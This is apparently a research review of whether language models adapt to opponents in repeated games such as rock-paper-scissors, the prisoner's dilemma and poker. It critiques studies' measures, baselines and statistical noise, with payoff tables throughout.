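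The effect was smaller against a bot that always beats the player's last move. The eight models averaged about 10 points under the usual rules and 6 under the reversed ones. Against this bot, a model that still uses the usual rules makes two mistakes that partly cancel out. If it has just played Rock, it predicts Paper and plays Scissors. But Scissors beats Rock under the reversed rules, so the bot also plays Scissors and the round is a draw.

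Georgousis and colleagues consider the payoff change a harder test than the reversal, but it hardly tests a model that can predict the cycling bot, because Paper is the best reply to Rock whether the win is worth 1 point or 3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from a profit to a loss when the payoffs changed. The change matters more against an unpredictable opponent, because the equilibrium strategy under the new payoffs is to play Scissors 60% of the time and Rock and Paper 20% each.

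The scores for individual models are rough, because each average with a single answer per move comes from five matches and the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged −2.6 under the reversed rules with a plain prompt, with a standard deviation of 17.9. Seven of the eight models changed from winning to losing, which is more convincing than any one of these averages.

Georgousis and colleagues reversed the rules before the first round, so their test mostly measures whether a model can set aside what it already knows about the game. Reversing the rules halfway through a match could help separate learned values from an opponent model, much as changing the payoffs does in the betting game. A player who expected bot 1 to follow Rock with Paper could switch from Scissors to Rock as soon as the rules changed.

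## Do language models adapt in the prisoner's dilemma, where one reactive rule suits many opponents?

Language models respond to their opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, but tit-for-tat would have produced most of the behaviour researchers have reported. There is much less evidence that models find out which opponents they can safely exploit.

As before, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

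### Why tit-for-tat does well against so many opponents

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, recall Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which tit-for-tat beat far more elaborate programs. Its scores over 100 rounds explain why. It earns 300 points from another tit-for-tat player and 300 from win-stay, lose-shift. It also earns 300 from grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. Nobody can earn more from any of these three, apart from a small gain from defecting in the last round, which is left out of the totals here. Against an opponent who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 99 of a possible 100 points.

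A high score against a mixed field is therefore weak evidence that a player worked out who its opponents were. Tit-for-tat does fall well short of the best possible score against opponents who never retaliate. Against a player who moves at random, it averages about 225 points, while always defecting averages 300. The gap is larger against an unconditional cooperator, where tit-for-tat earns 300 points and always defecting would earn 500.

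### Finding out who will retaliate

An unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat make a good counterbalanced pair, because the best response to the cooperator is to defect in every round, while the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. But the two opponents behave identically until the other player defects. The table gives the total points over 100 rounds, with grim trigger added for comparison.

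| Player | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Average of these two | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Always defect | 500 | 104 | 302 | 104 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 400 | 250 | 325 | 54 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, starting with defection | 500 | 203 | 351.5 | 55 |
| Defect once, cooperate once, then fit the reply | 498 | 299 | 398.5 | 102 |

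Alternating between cooperating and defecting is the best fixed strategy against the pair. Averaged over the two opponents, a player earns 5 points for defecting after cooperating, 1.5 for cooperating after defecting, and 3 for repeating either move. Alternating therefore averages 3.25 points a round.

The player in the last row tests the opponent by defecting in round 1, then cooperates in round 2 while watching the reply. If the opponent cooperates in round 2, the player defects from then on; otherwise it keeps cooperating. Testing loses the player 2 points against the unconditional cooperator and 1 against tit-for-tat, but it still gains 73.5 of the 75 points it would gain by knowing the opponent in advance.

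Even this score does not require an opponent model. Win-stay, lose-shift, counting 3 or 5 points as a win, beats every fixed strategy if it starts by defecting. A rule that looks at only the last two rounds can match the testing player move for move against this pair. It opens by defecting, then cooperating. After that, it defects whenever it has defected in the last two rounds and the opponent has not, and otherwise cooperates.

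Testing earns only 102 points against grim trigger, compared with 300 for always cooperating. Defecting in round 1 ends any chance of lasting cooperation. The player then spends two rounds cooperating with an opponent who now always defects, and earns 1 point a round after that. Compared with always cooperating, testing gains 198 points against the unconditional cooperator but loses 1 against tit-for-tat and 198 against grim trigger. If all three opponents are equally likely, testing averages 299.7 points, slightly less than the 300 from always cooperating.

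A player who always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may therefore have reasoned well about the opponents it might be facing. The experimenter can remove the risk by letting the player watch the opponent's earlier match against someone who defected once and then cooperated. A player who still earns only 300 from the unconditional cooperator either isn't using that information or doesn't want to exploit the opponent.

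### When the opponent changes in the middle of a match

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested what happens when a language model's opponent switches from one classical strategy to another partway through a match. They drew on a collection of 240 strategies and gave the models the payoffs and the history of play. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Ten people also played a fixed opponent, an opponent that switched strategies, and the best-performing language model. The paper does not name the models.

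According to the main table, the models took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch and people took 5.4. The results section also reports that the models were faster, but the introduction describes them as slower than people. The text also reports more cooperation from people after the switch, but the table gives 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the models.

The models' reported payoff is also puzzling. A player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can average at most 3.66 points a round, even if the opponent always cooperates, but the table lists 4.01 for the models. That figure cannot be right unless it measures something other than points per round, so the comparison with people deserves little weight.

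Another problem is that Singh and colleagues seem to use "recover" to mean a return to the earlier level of cooperation. When a cooperative opponent switched to defection, the models' cooperation immediately fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. If the new opponent defects whatever the player does, going back to cooperation is a mistake, because the best response is to keep defecting.

Reacting within a few rounds is not evidence of an opponent model, because tit-for-tat reacts to a new defection in the next round. A player using tit-for-tat would also miss some switches in the opponent's strategy. If the opponent switched from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation during a run of mutual cooperation, a player who never defected would see no difference.

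The paper also counts wins, which is a poor measure in this game. A player who always defects never finishes a match behind its opponent, and tit-for-tat never finishes ahead.

### Adapting to the length of the match

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments between language models and classical scripted strategies. Six of them began with two copies each of ten scripted strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Every player faced every other player in each of five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The last tournament put three language models against two scripted strategies. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, are now well out of date.

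The prompt stated the probability that the match would end after each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly to this probability, while GPT-4o mini did not.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation | GPT-4o mini's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's change makes sense. When a match has a 25% chance of ending after each round, always cooperating against tit-for-tat earns 12 points a match on average and always defecting earns 8. When the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.33. The figures are the same against grim trigger.

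Tit-for-tat would not have produced this change, because it ignores the length of the match. But the change required no information about Gemini's opponents. When a match is likely to last only one round, defecting is a good reply to almost any opponent, so the number in the prompt was enough to choose it. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and disappeared from the tournament after two phases.

Match length may affect some models' play more than others'. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes other work in which language models mostly cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat, and their play hardly changed with the probability of another round.

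Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated how often each model cooperated after each possible result of the previous round. These are the figures from the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, beside those for two simple rules.

| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Only the opponent defected | 0% | 0% | 16% | 3% |
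| Only the player defected | 100% | 0% | 33% | 20% |
| Both defected | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |

A reactive rule with four probabilities could reproduce either model's column. The figures combine all the opponents in the tournament, so they cannot show whether a model responded differently to the same result depending on its opponent. For example, the best response to an opponent who moves at random is to defect every round. A player that recognised this opponent would defect even after a round of mutual cooperation, but would keep cooperating with tit-for-tat. Separate tables for each opponent would show that difference.

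The same tournament had no unconditional cooperator, but it did include grim trigger, against which Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 70% of its moves. Since grim trigger never defects first, Gemini must have defected first in every match that included a defection. Gemini nearly always continued mutual cooperation once it had begun, so many of these first defections probably came in the first round, before it had seen the opponent move.

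One scripted player had an explicit opponent model. It kept a probability for each of four possible opponents (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector), updated these probabilities after every move, and played the best response to the most likely opponent. In the tournament above, it grew from two copies to seven, while no other strategy finished with more than three. But in the matching tournament with older language models, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy finished with six copies, grim trigger with five and the opponent modeller with three. Success depended on who else was playing, so surviving a tournament is weak evidence of opponent modelling.

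### What counts as modelling in a written explanation

The language models wrote a short rationale for every move, nearly 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, read a random tenth of these rationales and label whether each contained a hypothesis about the opponent.

The two coders agreed on 86.6% of these labels. They would have agreed on about 66% by chance, because the Google model labelled 73.0% of rationales "yes" and the Anthropic model labelled 85.5% "yes". Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60.

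The coders also applied different definitions. The Google model generally counted reasoning as opponent modelling only if it included an explicit guess about the opponent's strategy, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat". The Anthropic model counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as "they cooperated, so I will cooperate". Under the second definition, a tit-for-tat program that printed a reason for each move would count as modelling its opponent every time.

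The stricter definition is more useful, though a named strategy can still be wrong or irrelevant to the decision. In one match, Gemini correctly identified that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, and predicted a defection next. But it also reasoned that defecting would earn more whatever the opponent did, so the prediction didn't affect its choice.

In another match, with a 25% chance of ending after each round, the opponent had cooperated six times in a row. Gemini stated the identification problem clearly, writing that it was facing either an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocal strategy like tit-for-tat, and it decided not to risk a defection. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection would have lowered Gemini's score by only a quarter of a point on average, because it could have restored cooperation two rounds later.

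The opponent was actually win-stay, lose-shift, which responds to constant defection by alternating between defection and cooperation. Defecting from then on would have earned about 13.1 points on average, compared with 12 for continuing to cooperate. Gemini had described its uncertainty well but did not find the best response. This example doesn't show whether such explanations drive the moves at all.

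### Newer models and unconditional cooperators

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of 13 scripted strategies, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. Neutral letters replaced "cooperate" and "defect".

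Anthropic's strongest models cooperated in every round with the unconditional cooperator and much less with the unconditional defector. They responded to the opponent, but tit-for-tat would have done the same. They earned 30 points from the unconditional cooperator when 50 were available. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated with any opponent.

Over ten rounds, always cooperating averages 30 points against an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat, while always defecting averages 32. A model that always defects can therefore slightly outscore one that responds to its opponents. A model would average 38.5 if it defected once, cooperated once, and then used the opponent's replies to choose between defecting against the unconditional cooperator and cooperating with tit-for-tat.

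Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected, pooling the results across all opponents in ten games about cooperation.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

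Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as close to grim trigger, because the Gemini models hardly ever cooperated after a defection. But tit-for-tat also defects immediately after a defection. The two rules differ only when an opponent defects and later cooperates again, and these figures do not show that case separately.

The models differed more sharply in the last round, when Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell to zero from 54% in round 9, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at about 57%. Defecting in the last round scores higher than cooperating against every opponent, so Gemini's change was a response to the number of rounds, not to the opponent. The figures for the strongest models are rough because these models played each opponent only once in each game.

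A model may also cooperate because it prefers to. The Anthropic models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning more often than other models did. Researchers could test for such a preference by telling a model that its opponent will never retaliate. If the model still cooperates, the reason is not that it doesn't know how its opponent will respond.

Earlier results fit the same pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises 100-round matches in which Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated. Llama 3 did respond to its opponent, but it cooperated with the one opponent it could have exploited without any risk. Grim trigger also cooperates fully with an unconditional cooperator and turns against opponents who defect.

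*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the partner's strategy had a very large effect on cooperation by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The effect tended to be larger than in models that do not reason at length before answering. The newer models also cooperated every time in a variant where cooperation was the right choice whatever the partner did, so they were not just repeating a habit from the usual game. But tit-for-tat would also make cooperation depend heavily on the partner's strategy.

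Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, encouraged exploitation more directly by telling models to maximise their long-term payoff and study the opponent for exploitable patterns. Four models, including GPT-5.2, played ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat, an unconditional defector and a random player.

Ye and colleagues presented this instruction either as ordinary sentences or as a bulleted list with nearly the same content. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against the four scripted opponents. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, cooperation fell from 98% with the sentences to 23% with the list. A researcher who tried only one format could easily mistake an effect of the layout for a consistent way of treating opponents. Measuring cooperation against the unconditional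 cooperator and against tit-for-tat separately under each format would show whether the model's response to its opponents stays the same when the format changes.

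## Do language models adapt to their opponents in poker?

Published poker studies do not yet clearly show that language models adapt to their opponents. The best models now play small betting games almost perfectly without knowing anything about the other player, and playing that well wins money from weak opponents even without adapting to them.

### How strong the default has become

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate new two-player card games, most of them more complicated than Kuhn poker, so that models could not have memorised the solutions. Twelve models played 50 of these games. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they were playing, so they had almost no chance to learn an opponent's habits.

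The researchers solved 27 of the games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest models broke even, losing 0.004 chips a deal on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, chose a move that did as well as any other against the equilibrium strategy in 99.1% of its decisions.

A model can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one, since every bluffing rate in the one-bet game does equally well against the equilibrium caller. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models rarely randomise as an equilibrium player would, and that the strongest models almost always give the same answer in the same position. A fixed style like this can still break even against equilibrium play while doing well against some opponents and badly against others.

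Another of their experiments measured how well default play does against an imperfect opponent. Language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other models played against those strategies, sometimes with a description of the strategy in the prompt and sometimes without. In five games, the researchers could compute the best and worst possible replies, which they scored as 1 and 0.

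| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to chance. GPT-5.4's score of 0.81 came almost entirely from default play, since it could see only the opponent's moves in the current deal. Scores run high on this scale because the worst possible reply is very poor. Against the calling station in the one-bet game, the worst reply is to check every winning card and bluff with every losing one, which earns 0.2 chips a hand. An equilibrium bettor who ignores the station's habits would score 0.76.

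The two stronger models used the description almost perfectly, so they can work out how to beat a known opponent in games of this size. Across all 20 games, the description raised the models' margin over the opponent by about 0.72 chips a game. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test whether a model could gather the same information itself over many deals.

### What a program that never adapts can win

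Full-sized no-limit hold'em is harder. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, language models each played 5,000 hands against a program that stays close to equilibrium and does not adjust to its opponent. Every model lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 136 for GPT-4. Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

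The benchmark also included some very simple players, and the results show how much a program can win without a read on anyone.

| Opponent | Program's winnings per 100 hands, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Folds whenever it can | 65 |
| Never folds or raises | 241 |
| Bets everything on every hand | 381 |

The program won 241 big blinds per 100 hands from an opponent that never folded, in effect a calling station, without adjusting to this. That is about 48 times a strong professional's usual rate. Against the player who always folds, it won about 86% of the maximum possible. The maximum is 75 big blinds per 100 hands, because that player loses only its forced bets, which are half a big blind in one seat and one big blind in the other.

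As in the smaller games, crude bots lose because many of their moves cost chips even against an opponent who doesn't adapt. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* calls such moves value mistakes. A frequency mistake is a reasonable move made too often or too rarely, which costs nothing until the opponent adjusts.

Opponents that make only frequency mistakes, like the station and the over-folder in the one-bet game, are therefore more useful for testing adaptation. The benchmark's program does not adapt, so it gains from language models' value mistakes but not from their frequency mistakes. Its results do not show whether the models can adapt.

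### What Game Arena measured

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues designed their poker matches so that models could adapt to their opponents. They prompted the models to exploit opponents' habits and let the models look back over the earlier hands of each 100-hand episode. Ten models from five companies each played 20,000 duplicate hands against every other model.

The table gives results for five of them. The button is the seat that acts first before the flop. The last two columns show how a model in the other seat responded when the button raised.

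| Model | Winnings per 100 hands, in big blinds | Raised from the button | Folded to a button raise | Re-raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

The models clearly have different styles, but every measure of style is an average over nine opponents and all 100 hands of an episode. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do not compare a model's early hands with its late ones, or its play against one opponent with its play against another. The results show which models won and how they played on average, but not whether any model changed its play in response to an opponent.

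The models also had to explain each move in poker terms. These explanations may well mention an opponent's habits but, as in the prisoner's dilemma, that does not show that the habits affected the move. In *GENSTRAT*, a language model scored 9,778 written explanations for how much they reasoned about the opponent. More of this reasoning was not associated with higher winnings in the games where the opponent mattered most. However, those games were single deals, so the models had little evidence of how their opponents played.

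Grok 4's results are especially hard to interpret. It lost 60 big blinds per 100 hands to the near-equilibrium program in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, almost three times as much as Claude Opus 4.5, yet it won more than Opus 4.5 in Game Arena. It had a winning record there against only three of its nine opponents, but it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, whose losses gave the other nine models an average profit of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands.

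Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that Grok 4's frequent re-raising worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents. Grok 4 may have adjusted to its opponents by re-raising the weak ones more, or it may re-raise everybody, which loses money against sound players but wins a lot from players like GPT-5 mini. Comparing the two competitions cannot settle the question, because they used different prompts and stack sizes, and only Game Arena let the models see earlier hands.

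The Game Arena records could show whether models adapt to their opponents. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of its hands from the button, so its raises are very weak evidence of a strong hand. Gemini 3 Pro raised only 53%, so its raises are better evidence. A model that adapts should re-raise GPT-5 mini more often than Gemini 3 Pro, and the difference should be close to zero at the start of an episode and grow as the episode goes on. The complete hand histories are public, so anyone can check this without running another match.

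Playing style may also explain rankings when models write poker programs instead of playing the hands themselves. In Husky Hold'em, a benchmark of this kind, the top models' programs tended to be balanced or aggressive. Such a program can finish near the top because its style works well against the mix of opponents, even if it plays everyone the same way.

### Studies with contrasting opponents

Some studies deliberately give the players opponents with different weaknesses. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *EpiAgent* (2026) each include one opponent who folds too much and one who calls too much. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses opponents with a wider range of strategies. None of the three is a counterbalanced test, and neither is Game Arena.

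| Study | Opponents | Opposite weaknesses | Results for each opponent | Best fixed strategy for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Language models told to play a style, and one equilibrium program | Yes | Only as graphs | No, but includes equilibrium play |
| *EpiAgent* | Language models told to play a style | Yes | No | No |
| Cai and colleagues | One language model given different strategies | Varied, but not arranged in pairs | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
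| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Other language models | Not by design | Match results, but not style | No |

Nearly all of these opponents are prompted rather than scripted. A prompt might tell a model to play as a calling station who never raises, but the model may not follow it consistently. Without an exact rule for the opponent's play, the experimenter can't calculate the best response or the best fixed strategy, and can only estimate them from a record of the hands it played.

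### SAGE: equilibrium advice plus an estimate of the opponent

SAGE helps a language model choose its moves by giving it the equilibrium probabilities for its current situation, an estimate of the opponent's style that the software updates after each game, and notes based on similar situations in earlier games. Chen and colleagues tested it in Leduc hold'em using the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The opponents were a calling station, a nit, a maniac, a tight-aggressive player, a loose-aggressive player and an equilibrium program. Each method played 60 games against each opponent, half in each seat.

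| Player | Average winnings, chips a game |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.78 |
| With an estimate of the opponent's style | 0.93 |
| With equilibrium advice | 0.95 |
| SAGE | 1.14 |
| Equilibrium strategy, with no language model | 0.91 |

Equilibrium play, which does not adjust to the opponent, won 80% as much as SAGE. The best fixed strategy against these six opponents would win at least as much as that, and probably more, so adapting added at most 0.23 chips a game to SAGE's winnings, and perhaps nothing.

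Luck could also account for the difference. Over 360 games, SAGE won 81 chips more than the equilibrium strategy, and a player can win or lose 15 in a single game. In the Leduc test of luck-adjusted scores described earlier, the standard deviation was 5.76 chips a hand. If these games varied as much, the difference between two equally good players over 360 games each would have a standard error of about 0.43 chips a game, nearly twice the observed gap of 0.225.

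Chen and colleagues also removed parts of SAGE one at a time. It won 0.31 fewer chips per game without the equilibrium advice, and 0.125 fewer without the estimate of the opponent. On these figures alone, a better default strategy added about two and a half times as much to SAGE's winnings as information about the opponent did.

In a further experiment, the opponent switched from tight-aggressive play to being a calling station halfway through a match. After the switch, SAGE won 19 chips in total, the language model alone won 17 and the equilibrium strategy won 15. These differences are much too small to show that SAGE adapted better.

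The same experiment gave a clearer result in Goofspiel, a game where players bid numbered cards for prizes. After the opponent changed style, SAGE won 236 points, compared with 139 for the language model alone and 92 for the equilibrium strategy. SAGE may therefore be able to adapt when an opponent's habits are easy to see, but the Leduc matches were too short and noisy to show whether it does so in poker.

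One of the paper's example hands shows why a written explanation is weak evidence. SAGE held a jack with a king on the table, where the equilibrium strategy bets only 0.7% of the time. It bet anyway, explaining that the opponent was probably a nit who would fold, and won the pot. But it had put the probability of a nit at only 17.6%, barely above the 16.7% that a pure guess among six styles would give. The label on the test run suggests that the opponent was the tight-aggressive player. Betting was reasonable against that player too, but SAGE had little basis for the read it gave in its explanation.

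Departing from equilibrium is also risky. SAGE lost an average of 2.97 chips a game over 60 games to the version of the language model that had the equilibrium advice but no estimate of its opponent.

### EpiAgent: five hands of Kuhn poker

*EpiAgent* describes a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained by playing against itself. Before each move, the model writes down a guess at which of four types its opponent is: a balanced player, an aggressive bluffer, a folder or an over-caller. It then chooses an action. A match lasts five hands, and the player with more chips at the end scores 1 while the other scores −1.

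Five hands is very little time to learn about an opponent. Suppose the folder bets and calls only with a king, while the over-caller never bets and always calls. Working through the deals shows that a player should bluff with a jack against the folder but not the over-caller, and otherwise play the same way against both. The best fixed strategy never bluffs and averages 0.17 chips a hand across the two opponents, while playing the best response to each averages 0.29.

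Even a player who knows the opponent from the start therefore gains only 0.125 chips a hand from that knowledge, or about 0.6 chips over a five-hand match. A player also gets fewer than two jacks per match on average. The real opponents would not follow these rules exactly, but the calculation shows roughly how little there is to gain.

The most useful experiment in *EpiAgent* compares how the trained model plays when its guess about the opponent's type is kept, replaced with a random type, or replaced with the type specified in the opponent's prompt. The opponent is always an untrained version of the same small model. The table also includes a model trained in the same way but without writing down a guess.

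| Player | Average score in one seat | Average score in the other |
|---|---|---|
| EpiAgent with a random type | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| EpiAgent with its own guess | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| EpiAgent with the true type | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Trained model with no written guess | 0.11 | 0.19 |

EpiAgent acts on its guesses about its opponent's type, since it scores lower when they are replaced with random ones. But this comparison exaggerates how much the guesses add, because a good default strategy would probably do better than one fitted to a random type.

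The model with no written guess is closer to a fair comparison. It averaged 0.15 over the two seats, while EpiAgent averaged 0.18, a difference well within the variation between runs. That model could see the earlier hands of the match, so it may have adapted without writing anything down. EpiAgent had a larger lead in other pairings and scored highest on average across all opponents. *EpiAgent* combines the results for all four opponent types, so we cannot tell whether the agent bluffed the folder more than the over-caller.

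### MemoPilot: learning to write notes on an opponent

Cai and colleagues keep the playing model unchanged and train a second model, MemoPilot, to write it a short note after each game on how the opponent seems to play and how to respond. The poker variant is limit hold'em, and each "game" is one deal played twice with the seats swapped. Scores are average chips per game over five games, the first played without a note.

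| Help given to the player | Qwen2.5-14B as player | Qwen3-235B as player |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.36 | −1.46 |
| Full record of earlier games | −1.22 | −1.45 |
| Notes from an untrained 14B model | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Counter-strategy written by an experienced human player | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| Notes from MemoPilot | 2.03 | 1.31 |

MemoPilot's notes turned a losing player into a winning one, but they may have done so by giving good general advice. Both playing models lost money without the notes, so they had plenty to gain from just playing better poker. Every opponent was also the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, following different instructions, so MemoPilot could have learned during training what beats that model in general and put the same advice in every note.

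This is more plausible because MemoPilot has seen only eight hands against the current opponent by the start of the fifth game, which is very little evidence in hold'em. Its notes also beat the counter-strategies of experienced players who had read a description of the opponent's strategy, which should not have happened if the notes helped only by identifying the opponent. MemoPilot may also be better than these players at writing instructions that a language model can follow.

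Giving the player a note about a different opponent would distinguish between these explanations, just as swapping histories would for AlphaExploitem. Another useful control would be to give the player the same note against every opponent, using the one that earns the most on average. This would be equivalent to the best fixed strategy.

The full-record condition in the MemoPilot study is a better test of whether models can learn about an opponent unaided than the TriEx poker experiments, which supply ready-made summaries. Seeing every earlier game improved the two players' results by only 0.14 and 0.01 chips a game, so neither seems to have learned much from the record alone. Both are much weaker than the best current models, and they had only a handful of hands to learn from. The same comparison would be far more informative with a stronger model playing several hundred hands against opponents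 with opposite weaknesses.

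## Do language models act on what they say about their opponents?

In simple games, the strongest recent models usually choose moves that fit their own forecasts of the opponent, but those forecasts are often poor. Some older models could predict a very simple opponent almost perfectly but still played little better than at random.

### Scoring forecasts, choices and winnings

An experimenter who asks for a forecast in every round can check whether the forecast is accurate, whether the player's move is a good reply to it, and how much the player wins. A player can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, even in hide-and-seek. Suppose the hider goes left with probability 0.7, and the seeker gains 1 point for a match and loses 1 otherwise. A seeker who looks left then earns 0.4 points on average, and one who looks right loses 0.4.

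| Seeker's forecast for left | Squared error | Best reply to the forecast | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0625 | Left | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0 | Left | 0.4 |
| 0.51 | 0.0361 | Left | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.0441 | Right | −0.4 |

The squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, and the mean squared error is its average over many rounds. The usual baseline is a constant guess of 0.5, which needs no knowledge of the opponent and has an error of 0.04 here. The forecast of 0.95 has a larger error than this baseline because it is overconfident, but it leads to the best move. The forecasts of 0.51 and 0.49 have similar errors but lead to opposite moves.

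This score requires the opponent's true probabilities, which experimenters have only for scripted opponents. With a human opponent, they can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual move, with left counted as 1 and right as 0. A perfect forecaster of this hider averages 0.21, and the constant guess averages 0.25. The gap is still 0.04, but random variation in the hider's moves makes it harder to detect.

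Checking a move against a forecast is simple in hide-and-seek but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a tit-for-tat player who is expected to cooperate, defecting earns the most in the next round but cooperating earns more over a long match, so a player who cooperates is not ignoring the forecast. Kang (2026) makes this distinction between short-term and long-term play formally in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Under certain conditions, players who only predict the next move and reply to it end up close to an equilibrium of the single round, but they should not be expected to reach equilibria that depend on future rewards.

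### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case of a model failing to act on a correct prediction. GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. In each round, it earned 10 points if both players chose its favourite option, 7 if both chose the other, and nothing if they chose differently. Its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite.

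GPT-4 chose its favourite option in all ten rounds and earned 50 points, when matching the partner every time would have earned 85. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when they showed it the same match as an outside observer.

They then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began alternating in round 5 and matched its partner in eight of the ten rounds, which works out to 71 points. It would have earned the same total by playing its favourite option for four rounds and then acting on its correct predictions.

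The original failure may have occurred because GPT-4 had no room to work anything out before choosing. According to the 2023 preprint of the same study, the researchers allowed it only a one-token answer. Asking it for a prediction before its choice put the relevant fact into the prompt. Sticking to a favourite option can also be a reasonable way to make a partner give in, and GPT-4 had not been told that this partner never would.

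GPT-4 did use information about its opponent in another test. The researchers told it that the other player in a prisoner's dilemma would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which is the best response.

The benefit of predicting first carried over to human partners. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds each of the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. People who faced the version that predicted first coordinated with it more often and scored more in the Battle of the Sexes, but the two groups scored about the same in the prisoner's dilemma.

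### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them by responding rationally. They measured both in 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, mostly against bots that always played the same move.

They also calculated how much each player would have lost by always playing the best reply to its own forecast. The table gives all losses in points per round, relative to the best response to the bot.

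| Player | Opponent | Correct forecasts | Loss from following its forecasts | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | One-move bot | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | One-move bot | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | One-move bot | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | One-move bot | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | Tit-for-tat | 38.6% | 0.921 | 0.906 |

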